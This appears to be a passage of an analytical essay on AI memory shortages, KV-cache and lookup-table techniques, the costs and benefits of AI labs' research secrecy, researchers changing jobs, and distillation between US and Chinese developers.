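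There are two more reasons not to apply the 78 percent everywhere. First, Llama is a small model, and most LongBench tasks call for fairly short answers. Small errors might accumulate when a model writes a long chain of reasoning, because it builds on its own earlier output. Second, some companies had already saved part of this memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek stored the main cache at 8 bits in its previous generation of models, and going from 8 bits to 3.5 saves 56 percent.

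Better rounding can't save much more memory, either. Zandieh and colleagues proved that no method using *b* bits per number can guarantee an average squared error below 1/4^*b* on every list of numbers whose squares add up to one. TurboQuant's error is guaranteed to be at most about 2.7 times that minimum. Each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter, so even a perfect method would save at most about 0.7 of a bit per number, unless it exploited some regularity in the data.

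Companies can save far more memory if they design the model around a small cache from the start. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, September 2026) describes a model designed this way. One layer computes a set of keys and values, and several later layers reuse it. The model also merges the entries of neighboring tokens and stores the result at about 4 bits per number. Each layer keeps a separate, more detailed record of only the most recent tokens, which stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

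The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what the previous Flash model used and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used. At that rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 0.09 gigabytes, compared with 33 in the worked example. DeepSeek calls the loss of quality from 4-bit storage marginal but gives no figure for it. The new model performs better overall than its predecessor, so a good model can have a small cache. But the new model is also considerably larger, so the small cache may still have reduced quality.

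Once the cache is this small, nearly all the memory goes to the parameters. The main part of the model has 552 billion parameters, which take up 552 gigabytes at one byte each, so even a single short chat needs several chips.

### Moving parameters out of HBM

AI computers also contain ordinary DRAM, attached to the general-purpose processor that runs the machine. It is cheaper than HBM, but the AI processor reads it much more slowly. Developers can put parameters there if the computer can determine early enough which ones it will use.

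DeepSeek's Engram meets that condition. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that models use several layers of calculation to recognize fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great". Engram looks them up in a table instead. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into a row number, the computer fetches that row, and the model weights it according to the context. Because the row number depends only on the text, the computer can fetch the row while the earlier layers are still working. It can't do this with most other parameters that a model uses selectively, because choosing those depends on a calculation it hasn't finished.

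Using a method called Engram, Cheng and colleagues placed a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and connected it to a model with 8 billion. Output fell 2.8 percent, from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens a second, although the speed test used short texts and small models. In a separate experiment, they trained two models of 27 billion parameters each with the same amount of compute. The one with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

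A designer can't move everything into tables. The best results came from putting in tables 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that aren't used for any one token, and models with much larger tables got worse at tasks that require reasoning. DeepSeek's September model has a similar balance, with 196 billion of its 748 billion parameters in tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the model's lookup step took 20 to 23 percent longer from ordinary memory than from HBM, but this step is only a small part of producing a token. A compressed version of the tables was faster than the uncompressed tables in either kind of memory. It needed between 28 and 52 gigabytes of ordinary memory instead of 203, plus 3 gigabytes on each of eight processors.

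The benefit is smaller for research because Engram's tables are spread across the processors' HBM during training. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed to train the tables by keeping one running record of past corrections for each parameter instead of the usual two.

Ordinary memory is also in short supply. At the three-to-one ratio Micron gave, moving 196 gigabytes of tables to it saves only about two thirds of the factory capacity they would have used as HBM. In June, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported that Nvidia had halved the cheaper memory on each Vera Rubin module because its suppliers had not allocated enough for 2027. Nvidia planned to ship more modules with less memory on each, the same choice customers are making with shorter stacks.

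Two other substitutes avoid DRAM. SK Hynix is developing high-bandwidth flash, which would sit between DRAM and storage drives, according to 권 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] SK하이닉스, AI '공급의 벽' 첫 제시…"수요 감당 어려워"*. Nvidia already has a chip for serving models, the Groq 3 LPU, that uses no HBM and relies mainly on memory built into the processor, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). That memory is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so avoiding HBM this way would require many processors. If such a chip held half a gigabyte, a 70-gigabyte model would need 140 of them.

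### Cheaper use invites more use

Economists have known since the nineteenth century that more efficient engines can increase coal consumption, because people find more uses for engines that are cheap to run. The same could happen with memory. If each conversation needs a quarter as much memory but people hold five times as many, or make each one five times as long, total demand goes up.

DeepSeek's record suggests that this is happening. After reducing its cache 437-fold over several generations, it still writes that large KV caches "continue to strain HBM and SSD capacity". (SSDs are flash storage drives.) It attributes the strain to the growth of agents, programs that work on a task for a long time and accumulate a very long record. A session of a million tokens, the new model's maximum, takes as much cache as a chat of about 2,300 tokens did with DeepSeek's first model. DeepSeek wants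 to show that its compression matters, but as a user of memory it gains nothing from high prices.

The sellers expect the same. SK Hynix said that shorter stacks had not changed its forecast of HBM demand, and it sees fast-growing KV caches as a new market for flash, 권 and 박 reported. TrendForce raised its price forecast in September even though it expected chip designers to economize. It now predicts that the average price of HBM will rise 121 percent in 2027, partly because of a shift to newer, more expensive types.

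None of this proves that the savings caused the extra demand. Agents might have spread just as fast with larger caches, which would have made the shortage worse. Measuring the effect would require comparing how much customers' use of a model grew after its memory costs fell with the growth for a similar model whose costs stayed the same.

If use grows enough to cancel the savings, that is a stronger reason to doubt that the shortage will end than to doubt that AI can grow despite it, because a company that serves 14 people with the memory that used to serve three is providing more AI even if memory is still scarce.

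Research, however, may gain nothing, because customers may use all the compute that is saved. Take the company that the shortage left with 80 units of compute for customers and 40 for researchers. If smaller caches let it serve the same customers with 40 units, researchers could have 80, more than the 70 originally planned. But if lower prices lead customers to double their use, serving them takes 80 units again and research is back to 40. The company could prevent this by keeping its prices up, but it might then lose customers to a competitor that cuts its prices.

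### What would bind next

Hassabis predicted that the bottleneck would soon be "something else". The main candidates are advanced packaging, leading-edge wafers for the processors themselves, and electricity.

Packaging is already close to its limit, by some accounts. In May 2026, TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* identified the difficulty of stacking and connecting chips as a growing constraint on HBM, beyond the memory chips themselves. Shorter stacks add to the work, since using them to build 50 percent more processors means assembling 50 percent more packages. SK Hynix acknowledged that it would need more control chips and more assembly for the same amount of memory, and said it had planned for this. The big chip designers already use nearly all of the world's advanced packaging, so they can't get much more by outbidding others. Still, customers who ask for extra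 stacks presumably have a way to package them, so memory was probably in shorter supply than packaging.

The supply of leading-edge wafers looks like a less urgent problem. Making 50 percent more AI processors in 2025 would have raised AI's share of these wafers only from about 12 percent to 18. But if AI's use of them doubled every year and the supply stayed the same, its share would reach 48 percent in 2027, and AI companies would compete with phone makers for processors as they already do for memory.

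Forecasts for 2027 allow a rough comparison with electricity. 华尔街见闻's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E* reports that TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60 percent. In the forecast SK Hynix cited, power capacity more than doubles. If the industry makes 100 units of AI processors in 2026, then in 2027 there would be enough HBM for about 155 units at the present amount per processor, and enough power for a little over 200. Unlimited memory would therefore raise production by about 30 percent before electricity became the limit. If every customer changed from 12 layers to 8, the expected HBM supply would be enough for about 230 units, so shorter stacks alone would let production reach the electricity limit.

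The comparison is crude because one forecast counts a year's shipments while the other appears to count total capacity, and newer processors may each need more power. A data center can also wait years for power lines after its connection is approved, so the true limit in 2027 could be well below 200, in which case more memory would add even less.

Money could also run out before power does. If HBM shipments grow by 55 percent and the price per gigabyte rises by 121 percent, total spending on HBM will be 3.4 times as high. SK Hynix forecasts that the big cloud companies' investment will grow by only a little over 60 percent. Memory would take a much larger share of their budgets and leave less for processors and buildings, so a shortage that only raises costs can still reduce the amount of compute they install. If memory were plentiful, the companies could spend some of that money on more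 processors, but only as many as they can package and power.

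## The case that secrecy slows AI research

Google and DeepSeek both published the memory-saving methods described above, so any company short of memory can use them. But companies now withhold many other findings they might once have published.

### The transformer

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Most earlier language models had to finish processing each word before starting on the next. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once during training, so a computer with many processors can train it on far more text.

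Google used the design for BERT, a language model that it added to its search engine in 2019. OpenAI used the same design for its GPT models and then for ChatGPT, whose success surprised Google. Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google declared a "code red" and reorganized.

Google's researchers built the transformer partly on ideas that others had published. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published the idea of attention in 2014. Microsoft researchers published the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable in 2015, and a University of Toronto group published layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, in 2016. Openness reduced Google's lead over OpenAI, but without it Google might not have developed the transformer.

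### DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind also used to publish a great deal. In 2022 it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures Sifted took from the search company Zeta Alpha.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They now needed several approvals, and the company could hold back certain papers for six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some other papers at all.

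Besides worrying about helping competitors, the company was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look weak beside OpenAI's models, former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times. It even held back research on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Papers like these rarely contain a new method, but they can show other researchers which existing methods fail.

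DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). That reply doesn't contradict anything the scientists described. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so the rules probably existed much as reported. It is much less clear how many papers the rules stopped, and a scientist with a blocked paper has more reason to talk to a journalist than one whose paper went through.

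One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today, Márquez reported. Whether that means a delay or a refusal matters a lot. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after the transformer paper. If Google had held the paper for six months, OpenAI's model would presumably have come out about six months later, but nobody can say how long OpenAI would have needed if Google had never published.

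### What changed in 2026

DeepMind's clearest change in 2026 was in what its researchers worked on. In July the Financial Times reported that most of the original AlphaFold authors had changed jobs within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some had moved to Gemini and others to subjects such as enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science work, said that it had previously concentrated on single grand challenges and was now also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists. A company that moves scientists to a commercial product will probably publish less, even if it never blocks a paper.

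Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind staff also objected in November to contracts that forbid them to criticize the company. Those terms concern public criticism, so they are not evidence of stricter rules on research papers. Google has already changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

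OpenAI and Anthropic sought a say over what outside evaluators publish about their models because they were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

The two companies also withheld research for security reasons. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), an article by 字母榜 on the Chinese site Ifeng, reports that they had told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. Attackers could exploit the flaws before the affected systems were replaced, so there is a good case for keeping the findings secret for a while. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on the mathematics behind another kind of cryptography, all based on results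 from an unreleased Claude model.

Hassabis blamed commercial pressure for the decline in sharing. That cannot be the whole explanation if some of the most important results of 2026 stayed private for security reasons. But a company that wants to protect a valuable method can also cite security, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is real.

### Fewer papers, or less in them

John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues counted the papers from 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. They included only papers whose first or corresponding author worked at the company, which usually means the company did much of the work. According to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report for China Science Daily, they found 2,077 papers up to 2025, including 688 preprints. More than half the companies had none. OpenAI received almost 40 percent of the citations,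 yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. In 2025 the unicorns produced about one in a thousand AI papers.

This is evidence that AI startups publish little, but it can't show a decline, since many of them never published anything. The count also leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or parameters for others to check its results and build on them.

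By Ghosh's standard, a company can publish as many papers as before and still share much less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its design and the make-up of its training data. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators such as whether a company reveals the compute it used for training. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41.

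| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers gathered it | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers gathered it for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of this movement may come from how the researchers ran the index. Much of the 2024 rise came from companies using their reports to reveal things they had never made public. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also warns about. They also scored several companies for the first time that year, including xAI, which got only 14 points.

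Changes at individual companies are more informative, though the new indicators affect them too. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The researchers had to gather the information for some companies, including Mistral, which may explain part of its fall. Meta submitted a report, but its score still fell from 60 to 31. Of the six companies in all three editions, it scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. This is fairly good evidence that Meta became more secretive. Some companies also plainly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still had one of the highest scores.

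The index is a poor measure of shared research, however. By a rough count, only a quarter of its indicators cover information that would help another laboratory build a better model. Others cover water use, government contracts or protection for whistleblowers. Google lost only six points in the year that DeepMind's embargo became public. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, although DeepSeek's papers describe its small caches and lookup tables in enough detail for competitors to copy them.

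The most relevant indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* cover how companies build their models. Four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) score about five times as many points on these indicators as the other nine, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laboratories with the most valuable methods therefore tend to disclose the least about them, as one would expect if competition is the reason for their secrecy.

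### How secrecy would slow research

Laboratories that don't share their results will sometimes run the same experiment. Suppose four laboratories each use 10 units of compute on a method that turns out not to work. If the first had published its failure, the other three could have used their 30 units on something else. Hassabis said that researchers have to test many ideas at a large scale before they can trust them, so such repetition can waste a lot of compute.

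Repeating another laboratory's failed experiment isn't always a waste, though, since the first attempt may have failed because of a programming error. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, a single laboratory would succeed 30 percent of the time, but at least one of four would succeed 76 percent of the time. Researchers also seldom published their failures even when AI research was open, because conferences prefer methods that work. Secrecy probably does more damage by ending the informal conversations in which Hassabis's few dozen friends could tell each other what hadn't worked than by keeping failures out of print.

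Secrecy also keeps people from combining ideas, because a laboratory with one of two methods that would work well together has no way of knowing who has the other. Albergotti wrote that the big advances of the open period "all fed off one another", and the transformer is a good example. Suppose five laboratories each discover two different methods. If they publish them, every laboratory knows all ten and can try any of 45 pairs. If they keep them secret, each can pair only its own two, so together they can try only five of the 45. Progress would fall by much less than the number of available pairs, since most pairs are useless and no laboratory could test them all anyway.

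Secrecy hurts university researchers the most, because they can rarely afford to rediscover a method that needs thousands of chips. This also hurts companies, since universities work on ideas that don't yet have a use in products. Attention, for example, came from university-led work on improving machine translation. Academics can still study open-weight models, but they can't tell from a finished model's parameters which training methods the company tried and rejected.

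Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, made a similar argument about DeepMind's rules in 2025. She told The Next Web that researchers across industries would have less access to DeepMind's work, and that she found it hard to imagine the lab releasing another AlphaFold so readily. Her company builds AI tools for science, so it benefits from freely available research.

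DeepMind had already held back the code for AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3. It published the paper in *Nature* in May 2024 and released the code for academic use that November. In the meantime, Baidu and the startup Chai Discovery repeated some of DeepMind's work to build their own versions. This took them only months, partly because the paper described the method in detail. Withholding the description as well would cause a longer delay.

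A delay in publication can slow research even if every paper eventually appears. Suppose five discoveries each depend on the one before, and each takes a different laboratory a year. With immediate publication, the fifth comes after five years. With a six-month embargo after each of the first four, it comes after seven. If the discoveries don't depend on one another, the embargo only makes each one public six months late, and the number of new findings per year stays the same. The embargo also doesn't delay the next discovery if the same company makes both.

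### Evidence from genes and patents

No experiment has compared AI research done in secret with AI research done in the open, but economists have found situations in other fields that come close to one.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) studied the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data online for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, sequenced some genes first and sold access to them. Academics could look at Celera's data without paying but could not freely pass it on, and companies had to negotiate a license to develop a product from it. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, which took about two years at most.

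Williams compared the roughly 1,700 genes that only Celera held in 2001 with other genes, counting how many diagnostic tests later used each gene and how many papers examined its role in disease. She found that Celera's restrictions had reduced this research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, since the public project had reasons to sequence medically important genes early. Williams dealt with this possibility partly by following the same genes over time, and she found that research on them picked up once they became public, though they had still not caught up years after anyone could use them freely.

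A later study of gene patents helps explain this result. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found that patents made no important difference to later research. A patent gives its owner legal rights over an invention but requires the owner to describe it publicly, whereas Celera's contracts restricted access to the information itself. Together, the studies suggest that keeping information from researchers does more harm than owning it, although patents and Celera's contracts also differed in other ways.

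During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors under an order could not disclose their inventions, and the office stopped processing their applications. It lifted most of the orders when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2023) compared fields with many orders to fields with few. The orders kept the technology out of public view, as intended, but they also made it harder for companies to sell their inventions and for others to build on them. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960.

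In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu (2023) studied a law that instead reduced secrecy. The United States used to keep a patent application secret until it granted the patent. Under a 1999 law, it began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, which made the typical invention public about two years sooner. Inventors often seek patents on the same invention in Europe, which already published applications after 18 months. Hegde and colleagues could therefore compare American patents with European twins that the law did not affect.

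After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Very similar patents became less common, which suggests that fewer inventors were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. More distantly related patents overlapped more, which is consistent with inventors combining more ideas from neighboring fields. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. These are the effects described above, measured across much of the American economy.

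### Applying these results to AI

The figure of 20 to 30 percent is the most tempting one to apply to AI. In the earlier example, compute doubles in a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows sixfold. Suppose this growth assumes full openness, and secrecy removes a quarter of the year's improvements in methods. Methods then become about 2.3 times as efficient (3 to the power 0.75), and effective compute grows about 4.6-fold. At that rate, the industry would need a little over 14 months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 12.

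The true delay is probably shorter. Williams measured research on the genes that Celera held. Scientists who avoided those genes could work on others, so genetics as a whole must have lost less than 20 to 30 percent. AI companies also learn about each other's methods when researchers change jobs, and they can sometimes copy a model's abilities from its outputs. Even without a leak, competitors who see a product do something new learn that it is possible, which is a valuable hint. A two-year delay, as in the patent study, would also be very long for AI, and DeepMind's embargo lasts six months.

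But a better way to train models could help every laboratory with every later experiment, whereas most genes matter for a few diseases. Celera also let academics see its data and its restrictions ended within about two years, while an AI company can keep a training method secret until someone else finds it. The delay could be longer than two months a year if secrecy keeps the most widely useful methods from most of the field.

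The wartime orders are a weaker guide to AI. Companies moved away from fields in which the government might stop them from selling their inventions. OpenAI can keep a method secret and still sell the resulting model, so secrecy doesn't give it the same reason to change fields. Only Gross's finding that other inventors built less on what they couldn't see applies to AI.

### Whether secrecy pays for research

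Secrecy might instead speed AI up, because a company has more reason to pay for research if its competitors can't use the results. Suppose a new method would earn a company $200 million over two years if nobody else had it, but only $50 million if everyone did, because competition would force prices down. If the research costs $100 million, the company will do it only if it can keep the result secret, so openness would leave the whole field without the method. If the research costs $20 million, the company will do it either way, and secrecy only keeps the result from everyone else.

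This argument is stronger for AI than for most industries. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance, 许 reported. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta described the transformer as a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of it and nobody paid to use them. Executives who remember that will be less willing to fund a similar advance and then publish it.

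The patent study provides some contrary evidence. After the law changed, publicly listed companies that had been more exposed to long publication delays increased their research spending by about 4 percent for a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure. Publication evidently did not discourage them, and knowing what others had done may have made their research more productive. But these companies still had patent protection, which the AI companies in Ahmed's comparison largely lack.

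The history of AI doesn't settle the matter. Google paid for the transformer research and let its staff publish the result, but it had a very profitable search business and no ChatGPT to compete with. Spending on AI has risen enormously since companies became more secretive, but ChatGPT's success is enough to explain both changes, because it showed that AI could make a great deal of money, which gave companies more reason to hide their work. DeepSeek still invests in research and publishes its methods, but it trails the leading laboratories and probably has more to gain from outside attention and less to lose from being copied.

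Secrecy also makes it harder to hire researchers. Tom Hurd, founder of the data firm Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring had weakened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have put off scientists who wanted to publish. Current and former DeepMind employees also blamed low morale and better offers elsewhere, so the effect of the rules alone is uncertain. If that effect is large, secrecy may lead a company to develop fewer new methods.

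Another benefit of secrecy is that it can lead researchers to try a wider range of approaches. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015) reports on a programming contest that Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran on a problem in computational biology. Some contestants had to share their solutions during the contest, and others only at the end. Early sharing helped people improve existing solutions, but they also experimented less and explored a narrower range of approaches. AI may have a similar problem, since nearly every laboratory adopted the transformer after Google published it. Laboratories that can't see each other's work might be more likely to find something different.

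An embargo is a compromise between these effects. In the example above, keeping the method secret for two years is worth an extra $150 million. If that benefit accrues evenly, a six-month embargo is worth $37.5 million, and the company earns $87.5 million in total. That is not quite enough to pay for research costing $100 million, but it is enough for many cheaper projects, and everyone else gets the method 18 months sooner than under two years of secrecy. DeepMind's refusal to release some papers at all is harder to justify this way, because most of a method's commercial value is likely to come early, while other researchers could use it for years.

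## The case that ideas spread between companies anyway

Researchers who leave an AI company take what they know with them, including methods the company forbade them to publish. The laboratory staff who told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference were relying on this. Their argument is stronger than it may sound, because the most valuable thing a researcher knows can often be explained in a minute, such as which of two promising methods worked at full size, or which popular idea failed after three months of work. A new employer that learns this can avoid repeating the experiments.

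Ideas also spread in other ways. Some companies still publish their methods, and a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers without knowing how that model was built. Researchers who have read the same papers also tend to have the same ideas at about the same time. If most of the important methods spread in these ways within a few months, secrecy harms the field much less than the studies of genes and patents suggest.

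### Researchers who change jobs

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies. Its August 2026 analysis, which Nolan reported, found that 60 percent of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three direct competitors, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Many of the leavers had knowledge those competitors could use. Of all the leavers, 19.2 percent specialized in large language models or in multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, compared with 15.6 percent of the people DeepMind hired.

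Some of the researchers who changed companies were famous. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and was helping to lead Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold paper have left DeepMind.

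How fast a secret gets out this way depends largely on how many people know it. Suppose a tenth of DeepMind's researchers leave each year and a quarter of those join Anthropic, so each researcher has a 2.5 percent chance of moving there in a given year. If 20 people know a method, the chance that at least one of them takes it to Anthropic that year is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. If 200 people know it, the chance is over 99 percent. Within six months, the length of DeepMind's embargo, the chance is about 22 percent if 20 people know the method and 92 percent if 200 do.

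On those assumptions, the laboratory staff are right about anything a large team knows, but not about what a small team keeps to itself. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, but colleagues often leave together, as Jumper's did. Group departures make a leak less likely in any one year, though a competitor that hires half a team learns much more than one that hires a single member.

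The law allows much of this. California, where several of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In Britain, DeepMind has been able to make some staff wait up to a year before doing so, which is a long time in AI. Taking code or documents is illegal. US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But it is very hard to prove that someone learned which experiment to run next from a previous employer's failures.

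Hiring spreads ideas unevenly, however. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to Zeki's more recent data, Anthropic gained 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one it lost, while OpenAI gained 5.7 and Meta 3. Anthropic's technical staff has also grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022. At that rate, about 60 percent of the staff at the end of a year joined during that year, even if nobody leaves.

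Anthropic must therefore have learned much more from its competitors' former staff than they have learned from former Anthropic staff. A published paper would have reached all the companies at once.

Moving people between companies also disrupts research. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programs depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together over time. A company that loses three people from a team of ten may have to stop the project, and its competitor may need months to make use of the three. Publishing a paper takes researchers a few weeks of writing, and they can carry on with their work.

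### Why researchers left DeepMind

DeepMind still hires more researchers and engineers than it loses, but the ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026. If Zeki's researchers are right that the publication rules put scientists off, the rules partly defeat their own purpose, because competitors hire the researchers whose papers DeepMind withholds.

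The main evidence for this is that the two happened at about the same time. Nolan gives the ratio only for the two end dates, over three years apart, and the Financial Times reported the rules in April 2025, so the decline could have started well before the rules did. Much else changed in those years. DeepMind moved people from open-ended science to Gemini. Researchers complained that they couldn't get enough of Google's chips, according to CNBC, as cited by The Decoder. Meta offered enormous pay packages, and Fortune (2026) noted that shares in Anthropic and OpenAI might make even rich people much richer once the companies went public.

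The ratio can also fall because hiring slows, even if no more people leave. A laboratory with 120 arrivals and 10 departures has a ratio of 12 to 1. That ratio drops to 2 to 1 if arrivals fall to 20 or if departures rise to 60. Weaker hiring was certainly part of DeepMind's trouble, since its share of the hires Zeki tracks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

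The leavers' destinations are a further reason for doubt. A scientist who left mainly to publish would be unlikely to choose OpenAI or Anthropic, but 39 percent of the leavers did. Perhaps the rules mattered more to some of the 40 percent who didn't join any of the three big competitors.

A better test would compare researchers whose work the rules covered, mainly those in generative AI, with researchers in other fields, before and after the change. Zeki found that DeepMind was losing ground in language models and gaining it in robotics and machine learning for science. We would expect this pattern if the rules drove people out, but also if they didn't, because competitors most want to hire language model specialists.

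### Open papers and open-weight models

The companies with the most advanced models can learn from companies that publish more than they do. DeepSeek described its small caches and lookup tables, as well as GRPO, a method for training models to reason. It has a model write several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average, so the developer doesn't need a second large model to act as judge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little compute can compete, notes that big laboratories still follow the academic literature and can easily copy smaller laboratories whose models are open.

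Downloaded models also spread abilities directly. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Western laboratories now use Chinese models as teacher models and sources of training data. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69 percent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier.

Secrecy therefore holds back companies at the frontier less than it would if everyone practiced it. OpenAI can use whatever DeepSeek publishes and add its own unpublished methods, while DeepSeek has to work out OpenAI's methods for itself.

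Hassabis said in June 2026 that perhaps 90 percent or more of the breakthroughs behind modern AI had come from Google Brain or DeepMind, according to ifeng's Chinese transcript, *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026). He was defending his company's record, and the figure is surely too high, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies plainly built on many of Google's ideas. His examples, including the transformer and AlphaGo, came from the years when Google published freely, so they are better evidence for open research than for the view that ideas spread even when companies keep them secret.

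### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found this case and many others when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to companies short of compute because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

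In September 2026 three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They put the amount at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

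US officials had already raised the charge in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. A research center at Fudan University argues that the American campaign reflects unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

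The two governments agree on more than this suggests. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and objected only to large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones, so a company can break its contract with them by using a legal and common technique.

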